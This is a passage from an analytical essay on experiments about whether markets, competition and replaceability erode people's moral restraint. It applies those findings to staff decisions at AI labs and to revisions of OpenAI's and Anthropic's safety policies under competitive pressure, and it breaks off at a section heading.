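The market made no detectable difference when the number of rounds was equal. The largest gap, about five points, could easily be due to chance. Bartling and colleagues concluded that repetition, not the market, had caused the apparent erosion, and that the same was probably true of the mouse experiment.

Bargaining can hide the lowest sum a person would accept, which weakens the comparison. Someone who would settle for 8 francs but is offered 12 looks more scrupulous than they are, and this can happen only in the market. The researchers therefore also counted everyone who would accept a sum of 20 francs or less, which a generous offer cannot distort. The market still made no significant difference, whether people played one round or ten.

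The experiment could still have missed a modest effect. With about a hundred people in each group, the margin of error on the one-round comparison is roughly 14 percentage points either way. Bartling and colleagues said that their data do not show that markets are harmless in general.

#### What repetition did

The ten-round groups look so much worse than the one-round groups partly because of the scoring. Like Falk and Szech, Bartling and colleagues scored each person in the ten-round groups by the lowest price they had accepted in any round. A student who held out for 18 francs nine times and took 9 francs once counted the same as a student who took 9 francs every time. More rounds give people more chances to accept a low price, so this score gets worse with repetition even if nobody's average conduct changes.

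The share of people willing to take the money stayed roughly level from the first round to the tenth, both in the market and outside it, so repetition did not gradually weaken people's restraint on average.

The scoring explains only part of the difference. By median price, which an isolated lapse does not affect, about 57% of people in the ten-round groups would take 10 francs or less, compared with about 41% of those who played once. People who expected ten rounds were thus somewhat laxer even in a typical round, and since their conduct did not drift over the rounds, they were probably laxer from the start. Perhaps a choice feels less serious when it has only a one in ten chance of counting, which was one of the differences Breyer and Weimann had pointed out.

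Bartling and colleagues separated the 98 people who made ten rounds of decisions outside the market by whether their price changed. Of the 41 who named the same price every time, 41.5% would accept 10 francs or less, almost exactly the share among people who decided once. Of the 57 whose price varied, 51 went down to 10 francs or less at least once, but only 24 stayed there in every round. The other 27 asked for more than 10 francs in some rounds and accepted 10 or less in others. This could reflect moral licensing, in which people who have behaved well feel entitled to behave worse later, or people excusing a bad choice now by planning a better one next time. The researchers suggested these as possibilities but had not designed the experiment to test them.

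About 70% of participants gave in at least once in ten rounds. If everyone had faced an independent 41% chance of giving in during each round, more than 99% would have done so. The gap suggests that some people were consistently more restrained than others, and about 30% never gave in. This gives some support to the selection view's emphasis on who is making the decision.

### Staff who face the same choice repeatedly

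People at a frontier lab rarely face a safety question only once. A team that reviews dangerous abilities does so for every major model, and often again for each update. Whether their average or worst decision matters more depends on how harm occurs. If each careless release does a little damage, the total depends on average conduct, and there is no sign in the Zurich data that average conduct worsens with practice. If a single release could be disastrous, the lowest price a person ever accepts is the right measure, even though it made the comparison between markets and solitary decisions misleading.

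Small lapse rates add up quickly in that second case. If a reviewer has a 5% chance of approving a model they should stop, and lapses are independent, the chance that they approve at least one of twenty such models is 64%. If the lapses instead come mostly from a few weak reviewers, as the steady behaviour of many students suggests they might, the risk depends heavily on who is reviewing.

Competition could make this worse even if nobody's scruples changed. A lab that releases six models a year to keep up with its rivals needs three times as many approvals as a lab that releases two, so there are more occasions when somebody is tired or has used up their goodwill on the last argument. This is an extrapolation from students who made all their choices within an hour and a half, with only one of their ten rounds counting. Reviewers at a lab have months between decisions, and all of their decisions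 count. That might make them more careful, but the longer gaps also give colleagues time to pressure them.

### A newer test that finds some erosion

*Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) also held the number of rounds equal but, unlike the Zurich study, found a difference. Its markets, run in Amsterdam, had five buyers and five sellers, each of whom could make at most one trade per round. Every trade cancelled a donation of 1.50 euros for measles vaccine. One hundred people took part in these markets, and another 81 made the same kind of decision alone, the same number of times.

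In the first round, 62.0% of the traders cancelled a donation for 1.50 euros or less, compared with 49.4% of those deciding alone. Over four rounds, 89.0% of the traders did so at least once, compared with 59.3% of those deciding alone. The researchers concluded that such markets partly erode morals. They had not registered this comparison in advance, which makes a chance finding more likely.

The thirty-point gap over four rounds probably overstates how much markets weaken moral restraint, because it again counts anyone who lapsed at least once. People deciding alone were extremely consistent from one round to the next, so extra rounds added few people to the count. A trader's conduct also depends on what others offer, so it probably varies more, and extra rounds would then add more people to the count even if traders had no fewer scruples. The first-round comparison avoids this problem,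 but its evidence is weak, with a gap of 12.6 points and a margin of error of about 15.

In the one-round results from Zurich and Amsterdam, one team found a gap of nearly zero and the other a gap of about 13 points, but both estimates are imprecise enough that the results do not conflict. The difference in settings could also matter, since the Zurich students bargained in isolated pairs and the Amsterdam traders belonged to a group of ten.

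The Zurich researchers had measured the social norm only for a person deciding alone. Ziegler and colleagues also measured it for trading in a market. They asked participants how socially appropriate others in the session would consider it to cancel a donation for 1 euro in each setting. On average, participants rated this as somewhat inappropriate, and only slightly less so in a market than for someone deciding alone. Yet most of the traders did much the same thing. The market weakened compliance with the norm more than the norm itself, and compliance broke down almost completely in markets where no trader was pivotal.

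### Markets with a harmless option

In all these experiments, a deal causes harm, and participants can avoid it only by refusing to trade. Companies can usually also make the same product more carefully at a higher cost. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) built a laboratory market where firms could produce cheaply and harm people outside the market, or pay more to reduce the harm. In Switzerland, many firms and consumers kept choosing the responsible version over time, and consumers paid a premium for it.

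This is closer to what defenders of the labs mean by a race to the top. Still, according to Ziegler and colleagues, Swiss consumers made the fair choice about 14 percentage points more often when deciding alone than in the market, although the gap was not significant in every analysis. In a Chinese sample the drop was slightly larger. So the market may have reduced responsible behaviour somewhat while leaving much of it in place.

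FORRT's *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one follow-up study, from 2019, as a successful replication of the basic finding. The study again found substantial responsibility in the market, and it made little difference whether the harm fell on a few people or was spread among many. That is mildly encouraging for AI, where many of the possible harms would be spread across the public.

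But buyers can pay extra for a harmless product only if they can tell which product is harmless. The Swiss result therefore has the same limit as Smith's argument about reputation, and supports the defenders' case only for the kinds of care that customers can verify.

### Restraint shows in the deals people refuse

Falk and Szech's second piece of evidence for erosion was the falling price of a mouse's life in the larger market. They took the decline as a sign of moral decay, as if traders came to think low prices acceptable after seeing others accept them. But that market had nine sellers and seven buyers, so at least two sellers had to go without a deal in every round. This gave sellers a reason to undercut one another whatever was for sale.

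Sutter, Huber and colleagues (2019), in *Where to look for the morals in markets?*, tested this by running markets with and without a harm. Their 640 students in Innsbruck traded in groups of ten, and a buyer and seller who made a deal split 21.40 euros between them. In half of the markets, each deal also cancelled a donation that would have paid for 100 doses of measles vaccine. Some groups had equal numbers of buyers and sellers, some had six sellers and four buyers, and some had the reverse.

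Prices fell when there were surplus sellers, even if trading harmed nobody, and rose when there were surplus buyers, even if trading meant children lost their vaccine. Whether trading was harmful had no significant effect on the average price. With surplus sellers, prices fell more slowly when trading was harmful. The falling price of mice is therefore poor evidence of moral decay.

The students' scruples affected how many trades they made. They made at least 97% of the possible trades when trading was harmless, but only 67% when it was harmful and there were as many buyers as sellers. About 16% of people in the harmful markets traded at most twice in ten rounds, compared with 2% in the harmless ones. This makes sense because people who object to a harmful trade stay out of it, and those who remain have no reason to bargain differently.

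Trade fell much less when one side of the market outnumbered the other. With six buyers and four sellers, people still made 93% of the possible harmful trades, because when one buyer refused on principle, another was usually willing to take the deal.

High salaries and falling prices for access to models are therefore weak evidence about the scruples of anyone at an AI company, because both can result from the number of labs, customers and qualified researchers. The launches, contracts and job offers that people rejected would be better evidence. These are much harder to count, because companies have little reason to announce models they shelved, and researchers seldom tell the press about offers they declined.

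### Forty-five experiments on one question

By 2020, researchers had found an impressive effect and a convincing explanation for it, but also several conflicting results. Each team had used a different kind of harm and market, so nobody could tell how much of the disagreement came from these choices. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) set out to measure this directly in *Competition and moral behavior*.

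The organisers invited research teams to each design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour. Each experiment had to have one group that competed and one that did not, pay participants real money and avoid deceiving them. Ninety-five teams submitted designs. The organisers randomly selected 50, and 45 of those teams delivered working software. In January 2022 the organisers randomly assigned 18,123 people to the 45 experiments, about 400 to each. They collected and reported the data from every experiment, so no team could withhold a disappointing result.

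The designs varied widely. In one, participants solved puzzles and were paid 10 pence for each correct answer they reported, and those who competed could earn another 70 pence by reporting more than a rival. The researchers measured how much people exaggerated. In another, some participants competed for a £10 prize by positioning sliders on a screen, and everyone then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity. In a third, researchers awarded symbolic medals for performance and then observed whether people spent money to help or hurt others in their group.

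Across the experiments, competition made behaviour slightly worse, with an average effect of d = -0.086 (95% confidence interval -0.144 to -0.027). That is less than half the size of what is conventionally called a small effect. In a random pairing of one person from each group, the person who had not competed would have behaved better about 52% of the time.

Even this small figure probably overstates how much competition weakens people's scruples. In 26 of the 45 designs, behaving badly improved a person's chance of winning. In the puzzle experiment, for example, a lie worth 10 pence to someone working alone can be worth 80 pence to someone in a contest. A person might lie for 80 pence but not for 10 without any change in scruples. However, Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between these designs and the rest, though they had too few designs to detect a moderate one.

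The teams also rated the quality of one another's designs without seeing the results. The better-rated half showed no clear effect of competition, while the worse-rated half gave some evidence of harm. This difference may not be reliable, because an average over half the designs is less precise and the ratings did not predict the size of the effect across all 45. In four designs, people dropped out of the two groups at different rates, which can bias the comparison. The estimated average effect for the other 41 was -0.066.

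#### Why the spread matters more than the average

The effect varied between experimental designs by much more than chance would explain, which is known as design heterogeneity. Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect.

Suppose a competent team tests a new, 46th design on a million people, so that chance doesn't affect the result. If the true effects of designs follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the average, or -0.086 ± 0.331 (about -0.42 to +0.25). Zero is about half a standard deviation above the average, so about three designs in ten would show no harm or a benefit. About a quarter would show at least what is conventionally called a small harm, and fewer than one in a hundred would reach a medium effect of -0.5.

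If 10% of staff would approve a model they believed to be unsafe, and competition shifted everyone's willingness by the amounts just given, the average effect would raise that share to about 12%. The share would rise to 19% at the harmful end of the range and fall to about 6% at the other end. A frontier lab is in effect one more setting, and the average is a poor guide to where in that range it would fall.

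The mouse experiment's effect of about 0.6 is larger than we would expect from any of the 45 designs, given the range of their results. Much of the excess probably comes from comparing one round with ten. Some may also come from the laboratory setting, because the 45 designs all ran online, between strangers, with no video of dying mice.

Nobody yet knows which features of a competition make it harmful. Huber and colleagues sorted the designs by the type of moral behaviour, by whether winners got money and by whether bad behaviour helped people win. Together, these three features explained only about 6% of the variation in true effects. No team studied anything much like an AI company, where the stakes are careers and fortunes, rivals often know one another, and people disagree about whether the harm is real, whereas participants in these experiments knew exactly what their choices would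 do.

A member of one of the 45 teams has suggested an explanation for the weak average effect. In that team's experiment, described in Medical Xpress' *Does competition make us less moral?*, pairs of people competed at guessing numbers and then played a separate game that tested their honesty. Competition had a small and statistically uncertain effect overall, but while winners were as honest as people who had not competed, losers were less honest (d = -0.34). The team found this only by exploring the data afterwards, probably with about a hundred losers, and according to the article it has not yet been replicated. If the same pattern held for companies, the labs that are falling behind would pose the greatest danger to safety commitments, and an industry-wide average would understate that danger.

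## "If I don't, someone else will": what replaceability does to restraint

People in competitive industries often excuse what they do by saying that someone else would do it if they didn't. An engineer expects a colleague to take over any risky project they turn down, and a company expects to lose customers to a rival if it delays a model. Sometimes these predictions are correct, and refusing would cost money without preventing any harm.

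### When the excuse is a good argument

Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped hide Enron's losses before it collapsed in 2001, later said that the company would have found another finance chief if he had refused. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) quotes him as adding that this was no excuse, just as a murderer could not be excused because someone else would have done the killing.

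Fastow was separating the prediction that the harm would have happened anyway from the moral claim that people answer only for the difference they make. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, accept the moral claim, so for them the excuse is sound whenever the prediction is right. Others think some acts are wrong whatever their results, and they reject the excuse even when the prediction is right.

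The prediction that someone else will do it is easy to get wrong, because it requires a replacement who would do as much harm about as soon. If Enron's finance chief had suddenly resigned, the company would have needed time to find a new one, and investors might have looked harder at the accounts. A refusal still achieves something if it only delays a harm or makes it harder to carry out.

Some people go further and argue that the replacement would be worse. In 2016 Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, told parliament that if Britain stopped selling arms to Saudi Arabia, other Western countries with fewer scruples would quickly fill the gap. Defenders of a careful lab at the frontier make much the same argument. If they are right, taking part does some good, which is more than the simple excuse that someone else would do it anyway can claim. But the argument is hard to check,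 and every seller has a motive to believe it.

The excuse can also fail in the long run even if it is right today. Danzer and Holzmann (2025) point out in *Excuse My Behavior* that it ignores the effect of lower total demand. A traveller who gives up a seat does not stop tonight's flight, but if enough travellers do so, the airline will schedule fewer flights next year.

### Eight people and eight mice

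Falk and colleagues gave groups the choice from the 2013 mouse experiment, between receiving 10 euros and saving a mouse's life. They put 128 people into groups of eight, with each group responsible for eight mice. The members chose at the same time, without talking. Anyone who agreed to the killing got 10 euros and anyone who refused got nothing, whatever the others did. If even one member agreed, all eight mice died. Another 124 people each decided alone about one mouse.

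Of those deciding alone, 46.0% agreed. A group member's refusal saves the mice only if the other seven refuse too. If people in groups agreed as often as those deciding alone, the chance of that would be 0.54 to the power of seven, or about 1.3%, and the chance of all eight refusing would be 0.7%. The mice would therefore die in more than 99% of groups even if nobody's morals changed.

All the mice in the group experiment died. With only 16 groups, that was likely even if nobody's behaviour changed, so it is no evidence that groups make people callous. The share of people who agreed is more informative. It was 46.0% among people deciding alone and 58.6% in groups. The margin of error on that 12.6-point gap is about 12 points, so the true effect could be tiny or twice as large as measured. The people deciding alone also match the 2013 control group in number and result, so they are probably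 the same people. If they were unusually restrained, both studies overstate their effects.

The rise also doesn't show that group members cared less about mice. Refusing cost 10 euros in both settings. It saved one mouse when someone decided alone, but a group member who refused had only a 1.3% chance of saving eight. That is about a tenth of a mouse on average, so each mouse saved cost about 93 euros. A consequentialist who would give up 50 euros to save a mouse should therefore refuse when alone and agree when in a group, even though the minimum payment they would accept for actually causing a death is the same in both cases. Replaceability can thus make conduct worse without any moral erosion in the strict sense.

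Most participants overestimated their influence. When Falk and colleagues asked how likely it was that all seven others had refused, about half of participants said above 10% and a quarter said above 35%. Those who thought they were more likely to be pivotal were much less likely to agree to the killing, so more accurate beliefs would probably have made the group's behaviour worse. A minority seemed to act on principle, since 17.9% of those who put their chance of being pivotal at zero still turned down the money.

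#### What experience does

Falk and colleagues repeated the experiment with a charity for children with cancer. When people decided alone, 39.7% took 10 euros instead of donating 15. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice destroyed the whole group's donation of 120 euros, 58.3% took the money. The researchers then told the groups whether anyone had destroyed the donation, and ran a second round that participants hadn't expected. The share taking the money rose to 70.8% in groups, where the first round had taught people that restraint was futile, but barely changed among people deciding alone.

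In another version, 240 people chose one after another and could see what earlier members of their group had done. Those who went first took the money 43.3% of the time, about as often as people deciding alone. Once someone had taken it and the donation was lost, 145 of the 153 people who chose afterwards also took it. In the second round, the share of first movers who took the money rose to 76.7%.

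AI companies also act in sequence and watch one another. The first lab to develop a dangerous ability is roughly in the position of the first mover, who can still hope that restraint will last. A lab that gets there after two rivals have released similar models is closer to the position of the 153, at least if those releases have already done most of the harm.

### Markets where anyone can step in

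The mouse groups had no buyers, sellers or prices, but Ziegler and colleagues tested the excuse in a market. Besides the Amsterdam markets where each of five buyers and five sellers could make one trade per round, they ran two larger versions with room for 15 trades. In the capped version, each person could make at most three trades. If one buyer abstained, the other four could make only 12, so abstaining could protect up to three donations. In the uncapped version, any buyer or seller could make all 15 trades, so abstaining protected nothing as long as one other person on the same side wanted to trade.

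The profit that a buyer and seller shared from each trade fell from 3.80 euros for the first trades in a round to 0.20 euros for the last, while every trade cancelled the same 1.50-euro donation for measles vaccine.

| Market | Most trades per person | Share of possible trades made | Share of people who tried to trade for the last 0.20 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trade each | 1 | 75.5% | 16% |
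| Capped | 3 | 78.3% | 32% |
| Uncapped | 15 | 99.0% | 83% |

Participants made every possible trade in a practice round where trading did no harm, so the missing trades in the first two markets reflect restraint. Repetition cannot explain the difference, since every market ran for four rounds. When the people from the uncapped markets decided alone, only 9% would cancel a donation for 20 cents.

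#### A few bad traders or most of them?

The more scrupulous traders also joined in the extra trading once nothing limited it. Among people whose solitary choices put them in the more caring half of their market, 72% tried to make the 20-cent trades, compared with 94% of the rest. The result would have fit the selection view better if a few unscrupulous people had made all the extra trades, which the lack of limits allowed.

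Ziegler and colleagues checked this by filling some uncapped markets only with people with moderate scruples, and telling the participants this. They still made 99.8% of the possible trades. Removing the worst actors from a market may therefore achieve little if ordinary people take their place. The researchers doubt, for example, that dissolving Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, will end the American opioid crisis. They expect more from measures that let each person's choice affect the outcome again, such as limits on how much each can trade. A limit on total trades could backfire, because anyone who holds back leaves more of the quota to others.

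The researchers tested whether beliefs about others drive the trading by showing some traders figures from an earlier session in which many people had tried to make the 13th trade, and others figures from a session in which nobody had. The first group expected about 7.3 others to try, and the second expected about 3.6. Among those who had the first chance to make an offer, 70% in the first group made one, compared with 44% in the second.

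The figures may also have influenced people by suggesting what was normal, which is separate from any effect of being replaceable. However, people who had traded in uncapped markets rated cancelling a donation about as wrong as people from the other markets did, which counts against this explanation. One participant wrote afterwards that the selfishness in the market had "almost made me cry".

#### After the market closed

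At the end of the session, everyone decided alone again. People from the capped and uncapped markets now asked for about 20 cents less, on average, to cancel a 1.50-euro donation than they had at the start. This is moral erosion in the strict sense, because they lowered their price for a decision in which nobody could replace them. The drop was modest, and replaceability cannot be the whole cause, because the drop was almost the same in the capped markets as in the uncapped ones.

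People from the two larger markets also overestimated others' selfishness when Ziegler and colleagues asked what the typical participant would do alone. Those who had traded one unit each or decided alone were more accurate. The traders had seen frenzied trading and attributed it to selfishness, when much of it came from people who each thought that holding back was pointless. This mistake can sustain itself, since people who think others are selfish will expect to be replaced if they hold back.

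### Can a norm stop the excuse?

A clear social norm might make people refuse to act selfishly even when refusing changes nothing. Bartling and Özdemir ran a series of experiments on this, and in *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (2023) they concluded that their data are consistent with such an effect. Their 2017 working paper of the same title made a firmer claim, that people did not use the excuse "if I don't, someone else will" where a norm classed the selfish act as immoral. Where no norm existed, people were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could do so in their place.

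This is hard to reconcile with the Amsterdam result. Amsterdam had a norm too, since 841 of 1,022 participants rated taking 1 euro instead of donating 1.50 as socially inappropriate. The norm may have been too weak, as the average rating for trading was only "somewhat" inappropriate, or it may have failed because traders repeatedly saw others break it. Either explanation would allow both studies to be right. If weakness is the problem, a company could protect a norm by stating it more forcefully, but if visible violations are the problem, that will not help much once rivals have ignored the norm in public.

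Danzer and Holzmann found signs that the excuse can weaken the norm itself. They gave 2,414 people in Germany choices such as an 85-euro flight or a 110-euro train from Munich to Paris. The trips were imaginary, but for a fifth of participants the researchers gave one choice real consequences, either paying them the saving or funding the matching cut in carbon emissions. Some participants read that if they did not take the flight, someone else might. In the preliminary results, people who read such statements made more selfish choices, especially about travel and clothing. They also believed selfish choices were more common and more acceptable, and were willing to give up less money to avoid the emissions.

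Since nothing about the market had changed, this looks more like an excuse than sound reasoning about consequences. The statement that the seat might otherwise stay empty and go to waste had an even larger effect. A company that has spent a fortune training a model and then doubts whether to release it will be tempted by that argument too.

#### Votes and shared blame

Companies often make important decisions in committees, where the voting rule determines whose vote can decide the outcome. In *Moral Transgressions by Groups*, Feess, Kerzenmacher and Muehlheusser (2020) had groups of three vote on whether to take $1.50 meant for a charity that grants the wishes of seriously ill children. If enough members voted yes, all three shared the money. Some groups needed one yes vote, some two and some all three.

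Under the unanimity rule every member has a veto, so nobody can say that the others would have gone ahead anyway. If only replaceability mattered, people should have been most careful there, but they voted yes more often the more votes the rule required. The pattern held even among people who knew their own vote would decide the matter. It weakened when random votes replaced those of the other two members, which suggests that people feel less guilty when others have knowingly agreed to the same wrong. People were also reluctant to go against what their partners wanted.

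The evidence on voting is mixed. Ziegler and colleagues cite a voting experiment by Brütt, Schram and Sonnemans (2020) in which making people less pivotal had no consistent effect, and some experiments with majority votes have found no increase in selfishness. But the unanimity result is a warning for any lab that requires several people to approve a launch. Each additional approver is another person who could stop the launch, but may also make all the approvers feel less responsible.

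Another difference is that people who voted no in Feess and colleagues' experiment still received a share of the money if the others outvoted them, whereas people in the mouse groups who refused to kill lost their 10 euros even though the mice died. Lab employees can be in either position. Someone who objects in a launch meeting and is outvoted keeps their shares and benefits if the launch goes well. Someone who resigns over the launch gives up unvested shares and may not stop it. The replacement excuse is therefore a much better argument against resigning than against objecting.

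### How replaceable is an engineer?

Replaceability depends on the decision as well as the person. An engineer may be right that refusing to join a lab would change little, because the lab can fill the vacancy in a few months. But the same engineer could be irreplaceable just before a launch, if they are the only one who has noticed a flaw.

Scarce talent weakens the "someone else will" excuse even for the decision to join a lab. Suppose a lab would need six months to replace a researcher and would end up with someone 80% as productive. If the researcher refused, the lab would lose all of their contribution for the first six months and a fifth of it after that, or 40% in total over two years. People who use the excuse assume this loss is zero. For a researcher whose work makes models safer, the same 40% loss is a reason to stay.

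Very high pay suggests that someone is hard to replace. When Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million, it must have thought the next candidate would be much less useful, or badly wanted to keep this one away from its rivals. Either way, the researcher could hardly claim to make no difference. An early employee's huge shareholding is weaker evidence, because most of its value may come from the share price rising after the company granted the shares.

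A researcher's departure matters to the public through its effect on the whole industry, which depends on where the researcher goes. If the researcher moves to a rival lab, the industry loses nobody. If the researcher leaves the field and the lab hires a replacement from a rival, the industry still has one person fewer, because the rival now has a vacancy. The excuse that "someone else will" holds best when many qualified people outside the industry are waiting to get in, which is probably true for ordinary engineering posts but not for the most specialised research.

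### A company with a few close rivals

Labs have far fewer competitors than a trader in a large commodity market, so each lab's choice is more likely to decide the outcome. Suppose a danger arises as soon as any one lab releases a certain kind of model, and each rival would release it with probability 0.46, as in the mouse calculation. A lab's restraint then prevents the harm 1.3% of the time if it has seven rivals and 16% of the time if it has three. The rivals' caution matters even more than their number. If each of the three would release the model with probability 0.9, the figure falls to 0.1%.

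These calculations assume that rivals choose independently, but labs that watch one another closely do not. Falk and colleagues used the scruples they had estimated from the mouse experiment to calculate how groups of other sizes would behave if everyone predicted the others correctly. For groups of eight, they found only one stable pattern of behaviour and expectations, in which nearly everyone who reasons from consequences agrees to the killing. For groups of three, they found several, in which people have the same scruples but expect different things of one another. In one, 14.0% of people agree and the mice survive in about 64% of groups, while in another, 85.5% agree and the mice almost never survive.

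This calculation is about mice and is not a forecast for AI companies, but it suggests why a few rivals might escape a race that many could not. Credible evidence that the others are holding back could be enough to make restraint worthwhile for each of them. The calculation also suggests that labs do damage when they exaggerate their rivals' recklessness, as the Amsterdam traders did.

Many AI risks add up across releases. If four labs each carelessly release a model, and each release carries an independent 1% risk of disaster, the total risk is about 3.9%. If one lab holds back, the total falls to about 3.0%, even if the other three go ahead. The excuse fails here unless the rivals respond by taking more risks, for instance by using revenue from the cautious lab's former customers to move faster. How far they can do so depends partly on their spare computing power. A rival without the machines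 to serve those customers cannot take them on, just as a trader in the capped market cannot make the trades that others have declined.

Staff at a lab often disagree about whether their work does any harm, so some of the norms they work under are clearer than others. Almost everyone in the industry would condemn an evaluator who hid a failed safety test. There is no such agreement that it is wrong to help build the most capable models, and many of the people doing it think it is good. If Bartling and Özdemir are right, the replacement excuse should affect whether people help build these models more than whether they falsify a result. The norm against dropping a promised safeguard is somewhere between the two in clarity, and some companies have made it less clear by writing into their safety policies that they may relax a safeguard if a rival goes ahead without one.

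## What AI companies did to their written safety commitments under competition

### How a race wears down caution

Theorists modeled how competition might erode caution long before the big AI labs had safety policies. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team receives a random level of capability, then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't work as intended, the result is a disaster, which every team values at zero.

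The outcome depends on the number of teams (n), the highest capability a team can have (µ), and how much a team minds losing, called enmity (e). When µ is large, capability mostly decides who wins, so a team gains little by cutting corners on safety. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They then all choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more than losing to a rival, so the team gains εse/µ. The added risk, ε, hurts the team only if it wins, which has probability 1/n, so it loses ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). If this exceeds 1, they take every precaution.

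When µ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the risk is 80%. Teams choose less safety when they have more rivals because a team with a one in five chance of winning seldom suffers from the risks it adds, while a little extra speed raises its chance of winning by as much as it would with two teams.

The table gives the risk of disaster for µ = 1, using the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived.

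| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In every column, safety is highest when teams don't know their own or each other's capability. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which falls to 0.1 if its lead shrinks to 0.1. Although knowing how far along rivals are lowers safety here, knowing that they are holding back can still help, as it did in the calculation about groups of three.

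These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes a single race with one winner, in which every team understands the danger and accepts it. Real labs release many AI systems and share the market, so coming second is not a total loss, and a careless release can bring lawsuits and lost customers. These differences should make caution more attractive than it is in the model. But a lab that underestimates the danger will take less care than the model predicts. The model does show that teams can end up at a level of risk that none of them wants, without anyone becoming more callous.

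### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and added a rule for what to do if a competitor is less careful. Under the framework, a model has High capability if it significantly worsens an existing danger, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and Critical capability if it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI promised not to deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had worked out what safeguards would be good enough.

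The new clause lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to back that up.

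OpenAI reasoned that another lab's careless release raises the risk for everyone and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. This is the replacement excuse written into company policy, and its strength depends on the type of danger. Someone who wants help with a weapon will use the least guarded model available, so once one lab has released an unguarded model, another lab's filters protect fewer people. But a model that might act harmfully on its own adds a separate risk, which a rival's carelessness does not reduce. If OpenAI applies the condition about overall risk honestly, that condition should prevent it from using the clause in this second case.

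The last condition rules out the undercutting that makes safety collapse in the race model, where each team keeps setting its safety level slightly below the others'. OpenAI may lower its safety level towards a careless rival's, but never below it. If every lab followed the same rule, the least careful lab would set the standard for all of them. That would be bad, but no lab would have permission to go lower.

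Fortune (2025) reported that critics disliked the clause. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, made the more basic complaint that the framework doesn't specify how sure OpenAI has to be that its safeguards work, so it "isn't much of a commitment" even when rivals behave well. This seems fair, because a company that decides for itself what "sufficiently" means can relax its safeguards without invoking any clause or announcing the change.

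Competition plainly explains the rival clause, which deals only with competition. It is harder to tell whether competition caused other changes in the same revision. OpenAI removed persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale, from the risks it tracks under the framework. It argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that other company policies would cover it. This reasoning is coherent, but a company that sells a chatbot also has a commercial interest in running one fewer test. OpenAI also moved towards automated testing, with occasional slower investigations by experts, because it was releasing improved models more often than ever. Technical progress had made the faster schedule possible, but a company without rivals could have kept the slower tests and released less often.

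### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes this earlier commitment as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The company dropped the commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

Anthropic had already made smaller changes. In October 2024 it doubled one of the maximum intervals between full assessments, from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly. In May 2025 it narrowed a security standard called ASL-3 so that it no longer required protecting models against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the relevant danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and that few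 employees would be capable of stealing a model anyway. That argument doesn't depend on competition. But Anthropic first put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect that same month, and relaxing the standard just as it had to meet it invites suspicion.

The 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic will do regardless of circumstances from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, confirms that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. The more demanding measures, such as security strong enough to resist well-resourced attackers, are now recommendations for the industry. Anthropic also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress toward them, but the goals are not firm commitments.

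The remaining part of Anthropic's promise to pause is in an appendix about competitors. It applies only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. The table compares it with the older promise and OpenAI's clause.

| Situation | OpenAI's 2025 framework | Anthropic before February 2026 | Anthropic from February 2026, for highly capable models |
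|---|---|---|---|
| The company is well ahead | Safeguards first | Safeguards first | Delay until the risk is contained or the lead is gone |
| All close rivals are careful | Safeguards first | Safeguards first | Delay until its precautions match theirs |
| A close rival is careless | May relax, but must stay above the rival | Safeguards first | No promise to delay |

The last column is close to the race model with public information, where a leader's caution shrinks along with its lead. The promise is missing in the bottom row, where the model's danger is greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, and in April 2026 it clarified that it might do so. It can still choose to pause in those cases, but outsiders can no longer hold it to a commitment to do so.

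#### Learning or competition?

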